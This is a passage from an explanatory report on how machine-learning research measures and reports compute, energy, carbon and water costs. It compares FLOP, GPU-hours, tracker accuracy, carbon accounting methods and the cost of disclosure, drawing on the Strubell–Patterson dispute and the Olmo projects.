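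Even the energy per operation, α, varies. A chip can store numbers in longer or shorter formats without changing the FLOP count, but *CARB* (2026) reports that the choice of format changed the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.37 for the same network.

FLOP can be a poor guide to energy use when models differ in design. Henderson and colleagues ran a set of trained image classifiers and found that FLOP accounted for only 8% of the variation in energy between different designs, but 99.9% among versions of a single design, VGG. FLOP correlated strongly with energy in Cortes and colleagues' experiment (0.85) and in *CARB* (0.91). But the largest model that Cortes and colleagues trained needs about 300 times as many FLOP per image as the smallest, and almost any measure of size will track energy over such a range. Readers usually want to compare methods of similar size, so a high correlation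 over a wide range is of limited help.

Running time is a better stand-in for energy than FLOP, provided the chip is the same. In Cortes and colleagues' published figures, training time has a correlation of 0.97 with energy. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a study of language models for programming tasks, also recommends running time over FLOP.

FLOP can work well within a family of similar models. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) fitted a FLOP-based formula to some image generators and used it to predict the energy use of others, including ones with a different design and on a different GPU. Diffusion models produce an image by repeating one denoising step many times, so most of their operations are of the same few kinds, which may be why the formula also worked for the other generators.

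Across families, converting FLOP to energy only repeats the FLOP ranking in other units. McGinness and colleagues use Nvidia's published figures to derive a rate of 6.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kWh for running language models. In the example, this rate gives 295 kWh for A and 148 kWh for B, although B used more electricity. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) raises the same doubt about such conversions, which rest on a chip's theoretical efficiency rather than on measured power.

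Authors also count FLOP in different ways. Dehghani and colleagues give 17.6 billion per image for ViT-B/16, while Cortes and colleagues give 33.7 billion for the same model at the same image size, probably because only the second team counted multiplications and additions separately. If A's team had used the method that gives the smaller count, it would have reported 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and B's only advantage in arithmetic would have disappeared.

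### Location-based and market-based carbon

Carbon as emitted is also complicated to compare because a company can report either a location-based figure, which reflects the local grid, or a market-based one, which reflects the electricity it has bought through contracts or certificates. The GHG Protocol, whose rules are among the most widely used in corporate carbon accounting, requires both figures from companies that have such contracts, according to its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

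If the company that runs A's data centre buys certificates for 600 kWh of wind power, A's market-based emissions fall from 240 kg to zero. They are now lower than B's, although the method and the power stations that supplied the run have not changed. Meta's two totals for Llama 3.1 differ for the same reason.

The wind power need not have been available when or where the training took place. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* explains that a building in California can cover its nighttime electricity use with certificates for power generated in Texas during the day. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) notes that certificates also don't necessarily reduce emissions from the grid. If the wind farm would have run anyway, buying its certificates changes only who can claim the power.

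Two companies can also claim the same clean power. Suppose a grid supplies 1,000 megawatt-hours, 400 from wind and 600 from gas at 500 g per kWh, for total emissions of 300 tonnes. One company uses 400 megawatt-hours, buys all the wind certificates and reports zero. The other uses 600 megawatt-hours and reports 180 tonnes, because it uses the grid average of 300 g, which still includes the wind. Together they leave out 120 tonnes. Under the GHG Protocol, the second company should instead use the residual mix, the average for power nobody has claimed. Here that would be 500 g, which would bring the reported total to 300 tonnes.

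The market-based method doesn't help a reader judge whether method A or B is better, because it gives credit to whoever signed the contract. Many companies defend it on the grounds that it is meant to show what they buy, not which power station serves them. Their purchases may help finance new wind and solar farms, and they want credit for that.

GHG Protocol has proposed tighter rules that would narrow the gap between the two methods. Large companies would have to match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and the power would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. The proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Most respondents were companies, industry groups and consultants, and support for both changes was low. In July 2026 the organisation's standards board asked for more work on several alternative approaches. Argus Media's *GHG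 Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that the organisation planned a second consultation later in the year and expected to publish the new standard in 2027.

The location-based method suits comparisons between papers better, but authors still have to choose between a national and a regional average, and between a yearly and an hourly one. Henderson and colleagues' tracking software uses data for the smallest region available. It ignores purchased clean energy, because the contracts may cover power that will be generated in the future.

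Authors who rent computers may get their carbon figure from the cloud provider instead of calculating it. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate the emissions caused by the extra electricity one job uses, while providers divide up a company-wide total drawn up under GHG Protocol rules. The paper proposes adjusting the job estimates until they add up to the provider's total. That would help a company keep consistent accounts, but each job's figure would then depend partly on the provider's other emissions, so it would be no better for comparing methods.

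### Can a single score settle the matter?

Some researchers want to combine accuracy and cost in one number, so that a leaderboard can rank methods on both. Santosh and colleagues propose this score:

score = w × P + (1 − w) × (1 − C)

P is the model's accuracy and C its carbon emissions, each rescaled so that the highest value among the models compared is 1 and the lowest is 0. The weight w is 0.5 unless the user changes it. The emissions calculation uses a fixed 400 g per kWh, which removes the effect of location.

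In the example, the rescaling divides zero by zero if A and B have identical accuracy. If A instead reaches 80% and B 82%, and only training emissions count (240 kg for A and 300 kg for B on the fixed grid), the scores depend on which other models are in the table.

| Models in the comparison | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and a wasteful model (81%, 3,000 kg) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
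| A, B and an inaccurate model (20%, 270 kg) | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Nobody would choose either of the added models, yet adding either one determines which of A and B scores higher. With only A and B, the scores would tie even if B were 20 points more accurate, because the rescaling discards the size of the gap. Santosh and colleagues also publish a trade-off curve that plots accuracy against emissions, which avoids these problems. It would show that B is slightly more accurate and A emits slightly less, whatever other models were on the plot.

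McGinness and colleagues propose a measure called k, which describes how quickly a model's accuracy improves as its cost rises. The simplest version assumes that accuracy follows the curve 1 − e^(−kt), which gives

k = −ln(1 − accuracy) ÷ t

where t is the cost. (Their paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make every value negative.) They allow t to be FLOP, joules or grams of CO₂. If A and B both reach 90% accuracy, the choice determines the winner.

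| Unit of cost | k for A | k for B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.15 | 2.30 | B |
| Megawatt-hour | 3.84 | 3.07 | A |
| Tonne of CO₂ as emitted | 9.6 | 102 | B |

McGinness and colleagues recommend a more refined version, in which researchers fit a curve to the accuracy recorded during training and estimate k separately from the highest accuracy the model could reach. This addresses a flaw in simple ratios such as emissions per percentage point, which reward teams for stopping early, when accuracy is still rising fast. The result still depends on the unit, and McGinness and colleagues acknowledge that their software, which measures t in carbon, may be unfair to researchers on dirtier electricity grids. They tested the method on six models and three small tasks.

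Another suggestion is that researchers look for the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". A model qualifies if its accuracy differs from the best model's by no more than their combined margin of error, and researchers choose the qualifying model that uses the fewest resources. This is a sensible way to discourage heavy resource use for meaningless gains. But if A and B both qualify, the choice again depends on whether resources are measured in FLOP or energy. A model with a wide margin of error also qualifies more easily, which could favour authors who test on less data.

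### Comparing within a category

CVPR's organisers plan to judge efficiency only within a task category, so that an image classifier doesn't compete with a video generator. This would not help compare A and B fairly, because both are image classifiers. Categories can also be too broad. Henderson and colleagues built an energy leaderboard for four algorithms that learn to play video games, and no algorithm was the most efficient on both Pong and Breakout.

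Limiting comparisons to a narrower category, such as versions of a single design, would make most measures agree. Dehghani and colleagues found that one measure is often enough within a family of models, though the deep and wide transformers were an exception. But authors who propose a new design usually want to show that it beats a different one, so this limit would exclude the comparisons that matter most.

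### Chiu's five figures

Chiu argues that nobody can call a method efficient without specifying "efficient at what", and asks authors to report energy in kWh, carbon emissions, the grid's carbon intensity, PUE and the region where the computers are. Chiu also wants a common reference grid, and Henderson and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2020. They ranked algorithms by energy rather than carbon, because the time and place of a run may have nothing to do with the algorithm, and advised anyone comparing carbon to use a fixed carbon intensity.

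On a reference grid of 400 g/kWh, A would emit 240 kg and B 300 kg. At 30 g/kWh, the figures would be 18 kg and 22.5 kg. B's emissions are 25% higher on any reference grid because it used 25% more electricity. Carbon on a reference grid is therefore just energy in other units. It may mean more to readers than kilowatt-hours do, but it can't change a ranking. The emissions that actually occurred are still the right figure for adding up the climate impact of research, and B's team did emit less.

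PUE is a valuable item on Chiu's list because a reference grid doesn't correct for a data centre's energy overhead. Suppose A's data centre has a PUE of 1.2 and B's a PUE of 1.5. The computing equipment then used 500 kWh in both cases, and A used less energy overall only because its cooling was better. A reader can work this out with the PUE, but not from the reference-grid figure alone.

The list leaves out FLOP, GPU-hours and the type of chip, which is a large gap. Nobody could tell from Chiu's five figures alone that B needs half the arithmetic, or whether one team simply had newer chips.

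### Several measures side by side

Dehghani and colleagues recommend that authors report and plot every measure of cost they have, and limit their claims to the setup they tested. In the example, this gives no overall winner, but the disagreement between the measures is informative. On the same chip, A performed 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour and B a third of that. B's chips were probably waiting for memory or for one another, so with a better program or faster memory, B might save time and electricity as well as arithmetic. A researcher looking for ideas to develop might well choose B, while someone who has to train a classifier next week on the same hardware should choose A.

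The comparability objection is therefore a good reason not to rank papers by a single published number, but it is a weak argument for withholding the numbers. Most of the confusion in the example comes from missing information. If both teams report their FLOP and how they counted them, the chip and GPU-hours, the energy and PUE, and location-based emissions with the carbon intensity, readers can separate the effects of the grid and the building from other differences.

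Separating the method's effect from the chip's is harder, because nobody can reliably calculate how long B would have taken on different hardware. Researchers can avoid the problem by running both methods on the same machines, as Cortes and colleagues did, but that takes extra compute and gives an answer for only one type of chip. From the figures they have, A's team could fairly write that its method used a third fewer GPU-hours on this chip, and B's team that its method needs half the FLOP, but neither could fairly call its method more efficient without stating the unit.

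## How accurate are the numbers, and what should they include?

The comparison of methods A and B assumed that every kilowatt-hour figure was exact, but published figures are less reliable. The instrument or formula behind a figure can misstate how much electricity a run used, usually by tens of percent. Even when two teams both measure correctly, their totals can differ several-fold if one counts a single training run and the other counts months of experiments. For one project, the choice of what to count changed the total by a factor of 2,000.

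### How researchers measure electricity

A wall meter plugs in between a computer and its socket and measures all the electricity the machine draws. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used a basic household model and read its display with a camera and software. Such meters can cost less than €10. They leave out the electricity used to cool the building, which authors can add by multiplying by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE). A meter also can't divide its total between people who share a machine, and researchers who rent computers can't plug one in.

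Most researchers rely on sensors inside the chips to measure power use. These sensors calculate a chip's power draw from the voltage across a small resistor. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) took several Nvidia GPUs apart to confirm this and tested more than 70. Nvidia's documentation listed the readings as accurate to within 5 watts, but they found an error of about 5%, or 35 watts on a chip that draws 700.

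The timing of measurements causes larger errors. Nvidia's A100 and H100 sample their power during only a quarter of the running time. That sample represents the whole run if the load is steady, but may not if the load fluctuates. Four runs of the same short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. The counters in GPUs also refresh only 10 to 50 times a second, and *Magneton* (2025) puts the resulting error at up to 80% for operations shorter than a millisecond. Newer sensors can be more accurate. *PowerSensor3* (2025) found that one AMD chip's readings closely matched those of an external sensor.

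These problems matter most to engineers who want to know which operation wastes power. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) trained 500 image classifiers and compared the readings from Nvidia's command-line tool with those from a calibrated meter. The correlation was 0.99 for whole training runs but only 0.64 for single passes over the data, which took about 12 seconds each.

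Software trackers such as CodeCarbon, Carbontracker and Henderson and colleagues' experiment-impact-tracker run alongside the training program, read the chip sensors at intervals and add up the energy. They then multiply the total by the region's carbon intensity to estimate emissions. They don't measure fans, disks or the electricity lost in the power supply, and CodeCarbon estimates memory at a flat 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes. Reading a processor's sensor usually requires administrator rights, which users of shared clusters rarely have. Without them, CodeCarbon uses the processor's rated power instead.

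Rated power, or thermal design power, is the maximum that a manufacturer specifies for a chip or server. Multiplying it by the running time gives an energy estimate, even years later, without any measurement. The ML Emissions Calculator, a popular website, uses this method, which assumes that every job draws the same power.

### How far off are the readings?

Researchers often cite an error of 20–30% for energy-tracking software. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education, gives about 20% for CodeCarbon. The 20–30% range comes from Fischer, who ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation and compared CodeCarbon's estimates with wall meter readings.

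Kocher and colleagues also made similar comparisons during training, using a server with four H100s. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) did so in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* They trained a digit recogniser, which took about a minute, and an image denoiser, which took one to two hours on the machines with meters. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) compared rated power with measurements from servers with eight H100s.

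| Method | Work measured | Error against measured power |
|---|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | Running 50 trained models (Fischer) | 20–30% too low |
| CodeCarbon | Training image classifiers (Kocher and colleagues) | About 10% too low |
| CodeCarbon | Training two small models (Bouza Heguerte and colleagues) | 20% too low to 2% too high |
| Carbontracker | The same two models | 10–36% too low |
| experiment-impact-tracker | The same two models | 11–87% too low |
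| Rated power | Running 50 trained models (Fischer) | 40% too low to 40% too high |
| Rated power | Training on H100 servers (Newkirk and colleagues) | 27–37% on average |
| Formula fitted to measured servers | Training on H100 servers (Newkirk and colleagues) | 11% on average |

The 20–30% claim therefore holds for CodeCarbon when GPUs do most of the computation, and its errors have been somewhat smaller on training runs. The claim doesn't hold for trackers in general. The 87% error came from the one-minute job, and experiment-impact-tracker is designed to isolate one program's share of the power, so a meter on the whole machine will always read higher.

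CodeCarbon almost always underestimates energy use, though the claim about its error is easy to misread as "plus or minus". If Fischer's results carry over to another machine, a reading of 100 kWh means the true figure is between 125 and 143 kWh.

Fischer's error figures may not carry over to other hardware. He tested a single computer, and when he ran the image classifiers without the GPU, the errors for nearly all of them were more than ten times as large. The errors are in watt-seconds per thousand images, so some of the increase reflects the extra energy the slower processor needs.

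Some good results are also accidental. The server that Kocher and colleagues tested had 2,000 gigabytes of memory, which CodeCarbon assumed drew 750 watts when it drew only 12. CodeCarbon also left out at least 783 watts drawn by parts of the server without sensors, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. They wouldn't on a machine with less memory, which may be why Fischer found a larger gap.

Carbontracker also matched the meter by luck in the denoiser test on a server with eight GPUs, reporting 2.09 kWh against the meter's 2.10. Its total includes the building's overhead, estimated with a default PUE, but a meter on the server does not measure that overhead. Without it, Carbontracker's figure was 1.35 kWh.

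Kocher and colleagues recommend that system administrators measure the load missing from authors' readings once, with the server idle and busy, so that authors can add it. Adding it cut the largest error from 10.3% to 8.9%, or to 6.6% with an estimate of how hard the server was working. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* proposes a similar correction for personal computers, modelled on PUE.

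Energy estimates based on rated power can be too high or too low. In Fischer's tests, they were too high for small models and too low for large ones. In the denoiser test, the eight GPUs were only 14% busy on average, and the ML Emissions Calculator gave 4.80 kWh, more than twice the meter reading. Newkirk and colleagues found that even demanding training runs used no more than 76% of Nvidia's 10.2-kilowatt rating for an eight-GPU H100 server. That maximum is about 970 watts per GPU, above the GPU's own 700-watt rating, because the rest of the server needs power too. Multiplying GPU-hours by 700 watts, as Meta did for its Llama models, may therefore understate energy use, while using the server's rating will overstate it.

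### Which machines and which hours?

Even with perfectly accurate measurements, authors still have to decide what to count. Lambert and Luccioni found that some studies of AI's "life cycle" cover only training and use, while others also include data collection, buildings and hardware manufacturing.

Counting only the GPUs can leave out most of a server's electricity use. In experiments by Kocher and colleagues, the rest of the server used more electricity than the GPUs, even when all four were training. This is an extreme case because the models were too small to keep the GPUs busy. The Olmo 3 team multiplied GPU power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server, which puts the GPUs' share at 57%.

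Idle time is easy to miss because a tracker usually runs only while the program does. If a team reserves a server for a day and trains for half of it, the server still uses electricity in the other 12 hours. On the server that Kocher and colleagues tested, the parts without sensors alone would use at least 9.4 kWh in that time. Someone has to account for that electricity even though no paper's tracker will have recorded it.

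Including experiments usually makes the largest difference to the reported figure. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs of a language-processing system that Strubell had helped build. The team had run 4,789 jobs in 172 days, using 27 years of GPU time. Training the system once would have emitted about 18 kg of CO₂e, and the whole project emitted about 36 tonnes, or 2,000 times as much.

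Morrison and colleagues did the same for the early OLMo models, which range from 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. They believe they were the first to publish the cost of developing large language models, as distinct from training them. The total was 493 tonnes and 2.8 million litres of water. Final runs and experiments account for all but 22 tonnes, which presumably came from making the hardware. Olmo 3 emitted more than eight times as much:

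| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 65% |
| Final runs and generation of synthetic training data | 1,322 | 31% |
| Manufacture of hardware | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 | 100% |

Embodied emissions are a small share here, but the share grows as electricity gets cleaner. Newkirk and colleagues cite an assessment of Google's AI chips in which manufacturing and other non-operating emissions made up 10% of the total, or 30% after Google deducted its purchases of clean power. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (Mozafari, 2026) describes a 12-hour fine-tuning job in Montreal, where the grid emits about 10 g per kWh. Electricity accounts for 0.05 kg of the job's emissions and hardware for 0.02 kg. Hardware is therefore less than a third of the total, although Mozafari describes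 it as dominant in such cases.

Authors estimate water use by multiplying energy by water usage effectiveness, the litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. Data centres evaporate water for cooling, and power stations also consume water. Raza and colleagues use 1.8 to 4.0 litres per kWh for the two together, which gives 2,160 to 4,800 litres for the 1,200 kWh run in the earlier worked example. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on two of the OLMo models, gives 391 megawatt-hours and 1.1 million litres for their main training runs, or 2.8 litres per kWh. It reports these as lower bounds because they exclude manufacturing and later use. The result can be far smaller if an author counts only the water that evaporates on site.

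When developers adapt an existing model, counting the original training run in each adaptation's total leads to double counting. If every adaptation of Llama 3 included the original run, the sum would count that run many times. Raza and colleagues avoid this by asking developers to name the base model and report only the additional compute. They checked ten releases on Hugging Face, five base models and five adaptations. Developers gave the lineage of all ten, but they reported GPU-hours for only four of the base models and none of the adaptations. They gave no water figures for any of the ten.

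Raza and colleagues also ask developers to label each figure as measured or estimated, which would help readers judge its likely error. These labels are easy to get wrong. Their own sample report lists 1.76 kWh as measured energy, but they calculated it by multiplying a GPU's rated 400 watts by four hours and a PUE of 1.1.

### Cost per what?

*Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should adopt life-cycle assessment, a method engineers already use for manufactured products. The analyst sets the goal and boundary, lists every resource used and every emission produced, converts these into effects such as global warming, and identifies the stage that contributes most. The international standards ISO 14040 and 14044 describe the procedure.

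The analyst also has to choose a functional unit, the amount of service to which the cost refers. For a paint it might be one square metre of wall protected for ten years, because a comparison per litre would favour a thin paint that needs three coats. For an AI model it could be one trained model or one batch of answered requests. Fernandez and colleagues calculate the cost per unit, for requests, as follows:

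cost per unit = cost of answering + hardware's embodied cost × (time used ÷ hardware's lifetime) + (experiments + training) ÷ number of units over the model's lifetime

Suppose model X took 300 tonnes to develop and emits 0.1 g per request, while model Y took 100 tonnes and emits 0.2 g. Ignoring the hardware term:

| Requests over the model's lifetime | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 g per request | 0.30 g per request |
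| 2 billion | 0.25 g per request | 0.25 g per request |
| 10 billion | 0.13 g per request | 0.21 g per request |

Y has a third of the emissions per trained model, but the comparison per request depends on how many people use it. Fernandez and colleagues find that for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the environmental impact per request is very sensitive to the number of requests until that number reaches tens of billions.

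Critics reply that a full assessment is often unnecessary because one stage accounts for most of the impact. Meta and Google have attributed 70% and 60% of their AI power use, respectively, to answering requests, while development accounts for nearly all the impact of research models that few people use. This argument is reasonable for most conference papers, which could define the unit as one trained model and leave out its later use. It is weaker for a paper that proposes using more energy in training to save energy later, since that claim depends on both stages.

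The harder objection is that much of the information is secret. Fernandez and colleagues answer that analysts can fill the gaps with typical values from other sources, but this practice led to the best-known mistake in the field.

### The Strubell–Patterson dispute

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. A program proposes many designs, trains each for a while and keeps the best. In 2019 a Google team used it to find the Evolved Transformer, which matched the original transformer's accuracy with less computation.

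Strubell and colleagues estimated the resources used by the search from Google's paper, which reported that it ran for 979 million training steps and that 300,000 steps of the base model took ten hours on a TPU v2, one of Google's own AI chips. That comes to about 32,600 TPU-hours. They left the carbon figure for this estimate blank because there was no public information on how much power the chip drew.

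They also estimated the emissions as if the search had run on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The original transformer had taken 84 hours for 300,000 steps on that hardware, so 979 million steps would take about 274,000 hours. Using 1,515 watts for the eight GPUs and their server, a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of the American grid, they calculated emissions of 626,155 pounds of CO₂e, or 284 tonnes.

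In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the figure for the hardware and data centre the team had actually used. They got 3.2 tonnes and reported that the earlier estimate of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high. Dividing 284 by 3.2 gives about 89, and the small difference comes from rounding. *Primer* (2021), a later Google paper, gives the chip-days, PUE and carbon intensity behind the 3.2 tonnes, and the power and energy in the last column follow from these.

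| | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 |
| Chip-hours | 2.19 million | 32,640 |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 189 W | about 207 W |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Energy | 656,000 kWh | about 7,400 kWh |
| Carbon intensity | 433 g/kWh | 431 g/kWh |
| Emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

Most of the gap comes from chip-hours, which differ 67-fold. In the GPU estimate, 300,000 steps take 672 chip-hours (84 hours on eight chips), and in the TPU estimate they take ten (ten hours on one chip). Part of this difference is speed, since Patterson and colleagues found the TPU v2 to be 4.3 times as fast as the P100 on the large version of the transformer. The remaining factor of about 15 comes from model size, because the GPU estimate used that large version, with 213 million parameters, and the TPU estimate used a smaller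 base model. The more efficient data centre explains a factor of only 1.4, and cleaner electricity explains none of the gap.

Patterson and colleagues later published an average power of 221 watts for a TPU v2. With that number and the same PUE and grid, Strubell and colleagues' formula would have given a better estimate of 4.9 tonnes for their TPU-hours, about one and a half times the corrected figure.

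Their estimate for an ordinary training run was much closer but too low. They estimated 201 kWh for the large transformer, while Patterson and colleagues calculated 316 kWh from power measurements on the same type of GPU.

The wrong figure spread much more widely than the method behind it. In their opening table, Strubell and colleagues listed the 626,155 pounds under "Training one model (GPU)", a few lines below the 126,000 pounds that an average car emits over its lifetime. In June 2019 *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline that equated training one AI model with the lifetime emissions of five cars. The same table gave 192 pounds for training the large transformer once. The rest came from a search that one team ran, and anyone could reuse its result.

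Patterson and colleagues concluded that the people who train a model should calculate its footprint, since outsiders find it hard to uncover the details afterwards. They endorsed the earlier recommendation that authors publish the number of chips and the training time, and recommended reporting energy use and CO₂e as well. They also argued that the search for the Evolved Transformer had prevented more emissions than it caused, because using the model in a single Google chatbot, Meena, saved 48 tonnes of CO₂e, 15 times what the search emitted. If the search had emitted 284 tonnes, the savings from Meena alone would have offset only a sixth of that.

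Google's researchers had an interest in reporting a low number, and outsiders can't audit the company's power data. But the chip-hours match what Strubell and colleagues had worked out from Google's earlier paper, which is good evidence for the correction. Some of Patterson and colleagues' other comparisons favour Google more. They estimate that the Evolved Transformer, Google's chips and an Iowa data centre together cut training emissions 57-fold, but this figure deducts Google's purchases of clean power on the local grid. Without the deduction, the reduction is about 9.5-fold.

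Strubell and colleagues had based their recommendations mainly on other evidence, such as the logs of their own project, which the correction did not affect. Strubell also co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission* with Luccioni and two others. It traces popular misconceptions about AI's footprint to best-effort estimates that were inaccurate or lost their context as the media and other researchers repeated them. Its explanation is that developers release too little data. That is only partly fair in the case of the architecture search. Google did not disclose details about its chips, so outsiders had to guess, but Strubell and colleagues chose to base their guess on a much larger model and published it without a range.

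### When is a rough figure good enough?

Raza and colleagues argue that imperfect reporting is better than none, because its purpose is to show orders of magnitude and trends. They are right for many questions. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model emitted about 360 times as much as training BLOOM, and none of the errors in the table of tools is large enough to reverse that. Wang and colleagues put a margin of 40% either way on their total for popular open models, so Llama 3.1's share could be anywhere from 14% to 32%. Even 14% is a large share for a single family of models.

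A 30% error matters when the gap between two methods is about as small. Suppose method A is reported to use 600 kWh and method B 750. If A's team used CodeCarbon and B's team used a wall meter, A's true figure could be between 750 and 857 kWh, and B would have used no more energy than A. If both teams had used CodeCarbon on the same kind of machine, both readings would probably be low by a similar proportion, and A would still have used less. Estimates from rated power are less reliable for comparing methods, because their error changes with the size of the model.

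Carbon estimates are usually less certain than energy estimates. When Raza and colleagues varied their assumptions about how hard the chips worked, the PUE and the grid's carbon intensity, their estimates ranged from 301 to 984 tonnes for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, and from 1,584 to 12,816 tonnes for GPT-4. Without the variation in grid assumptions, both ranges shrink to less than a factor of two. Naming the region where a model was trained would therefore often improve a carbon figure more than a better power sensor would. Even when the region is known, yearly or national averages can be wrong by a factor of two to three, according to Mozafari.

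Differences in what figures include can reverse a comparison even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose a rival project used three times Olmo 3's 8.34 million GPU-hours, spent the same 18% of them on its final runs, and published only the hours for those runs. Its figure would be about 4.5 million, and readers who assumed that both totals covered the same things would conclude that the rival was almost twice as efficient.

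Sceptics also worry that authors will deliberately understate their figures. Raza and colleagues reply that anyone can roughly check the figures by multiplying hardware by running time. This would expose a team that reported a tenth of the electricity its GPUs must have used, but not one that left out its failed runs, because the GPU-hours for those runs would be missing too.

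## What does reporting cost, and who pays?

Naming a GPU takes a few seconds, but a full account of a project, including failed runs and a credible energy figure, takes longer. Critics of routine reporting doubt that it is worth the effort. The burden consists of several separate tasks, which are recording runs, reconstructing the ones nobody recorded, getting energy data from whoever owns the machines, filling in forms and reading them. Authors also risk being judged unfavourably for the numbers they report.

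### Recording runs, or reconstructing them

On a shared cluster, a scheduler assigns jobs to GPUs and records how many each job had and for how long. Authors with access to those records can report GPU-hours without measuring anything. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) takes its hours from the scheduler and lists 279.6 GPU-hours on one type of chip and smaller amounts on four others, pilots and check runs included.

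Schedulers count every allocated GPU, whether or not it was busy. They don't record which paper a job was for, so a researcher with two projects has to label the jobs.

Without records, compute is harder to report and the figures are less precise. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) estimates that its main set of 2,160 training runs took 260 to 415 GPU-hours, based on scaled-up timings from other runs. Another ten runs overlapped on a shared machine. Their durations add up to 105 hours, but all ten ran within an 11.2-hour window, so the two ways of counting differ almost tenfold. The paper assumes a single GPU and counts them as 11.2 GPU-hours. It could not give a figure for CPUs because nobody had recorded how many cores were active, and it gives no total for the project.

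Most authors seem to know roughly how much compute they used. When Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors, they obtained GPU-hours for 281 of 312 papers, but their software found GPU-hours in the text of only 32 of those 281. The authors were volunteers, and nobody checked their answers against logs, so some figures may be inaccurate. Still, lost information was probably not the main obstacle to reporting for these papers.

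When a paper leaves out its compute figure, readers have to work it out themselves, and often they can't. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* checked 240 papers by hand and found that some gave a duration, while others gave a number of runs or a count of tokens. Converting these into GPU-hours would have required extra assumptions, so the study gave up on measuring consumption and looked at hardware instead.

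A paper can report even its development compute in one sentence. The checklist in *Mesh-Free Convolution* (2026) gives about 140 GPU-hours for the reported experiments and about 350 for the whole project. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) gives about 200 and 300. These round figures are presumably estimates, but a reader learns much more from them than from a yes or no.

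### Energy data from someone else's machines

Energy figures are harder to obtain than GPU-hours because the people who train models often don't control the computers. Mozafari notes that researchers in health, social science and small laboratories often lack permission to install monitoring software on shared clusters, and must rely on rough manual estimates.

Valko, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR+S*, found the same complaint in a survey about adding environmental information to research data and software. Respondents also mentioned the time involved, the lack of standard tools and their own lack of expertise. They thought it more practical to report hardware and software details than energy. The survey had only 40 valid responses, and the team recruited partly through groups concerned with green software, so respondents were probably more sympathetic than most researchers. Of the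 21 experts who answered a question about compulsory disclosure of the methods and tools behind an energy figure, 13 supported it, but the question did not cover disclosing the figure itself.

A cluster's logs aren't enough to determine how much electricity each project used. In one of Mozafari's example scenarios, several projects share a server with eight A100 GPUs, which runs for 1,400 GPU-hours in a month and uses 1,900 kWh. In another, an A100 draws about 420 watts while training. At that rate, 1,400 GPU-hours would account for about 590 kWh, less than a third of the total. The rest presumably went to other parts of the server and to idle time, and someone has to decide how to divide it among the projects.

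Cluster managers are better placed than students to estimate energy use. They could measure each server once, as Kocher and colleagues recommend, decide how to account for idle time, and add an energy estimate to every job record. Valko and colleagues likewise conclude that universities and laboratories should build the tools into shared systems. For rented machines, Raza and colleagues ask cloud providers to supply carbon intensity and water use for each job. These changes would move the work from thousands of authors to a few organisations, which would have to be willing to do it.

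### Five minutes, and what they leave out

CVPR, unusually, has estimated how long its form takes to complete. It received 16,092 submissions in 2026, so the estimates can be scaled up.

| Part of the form | CVPR's estimate per paper | Total if every submission did it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and confirmation (mandatory) | 5 minutes | 1,340 hours |
| Compute for the final model and strongest baseline | 10–15 minutes | 2,700–4,000 hours |
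| Compute for the whole project | "Additional time" | Unknown |
| Anonymised training logs | Time to anonymise them | Unknown |

The mandatory part takes little time. If each submission receives three reviews of three hours each, which is a modest assumption, five minutes of reporting is less than 1% of the time spent reviewing it.

The estimates cover only filling in the form, and most of the work comes earlier. Ten to fifteen minutes may be enough for an author who already has the GPU-hours, but one who has to search three months of cloud bills, or ask a co-author who has since left, will need much longer. CVPR gave no time estimate for the part on failed experiments, where records are likely to be missing. A team that labelled its jobs from the start might complete that part in minutes, while a team that did not might be unable to complete it honestly.

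Authors evidently raised the problem of finding time to gather records, since CVPR's clarification accepts a lack of time to do so as a reason for not reporting.

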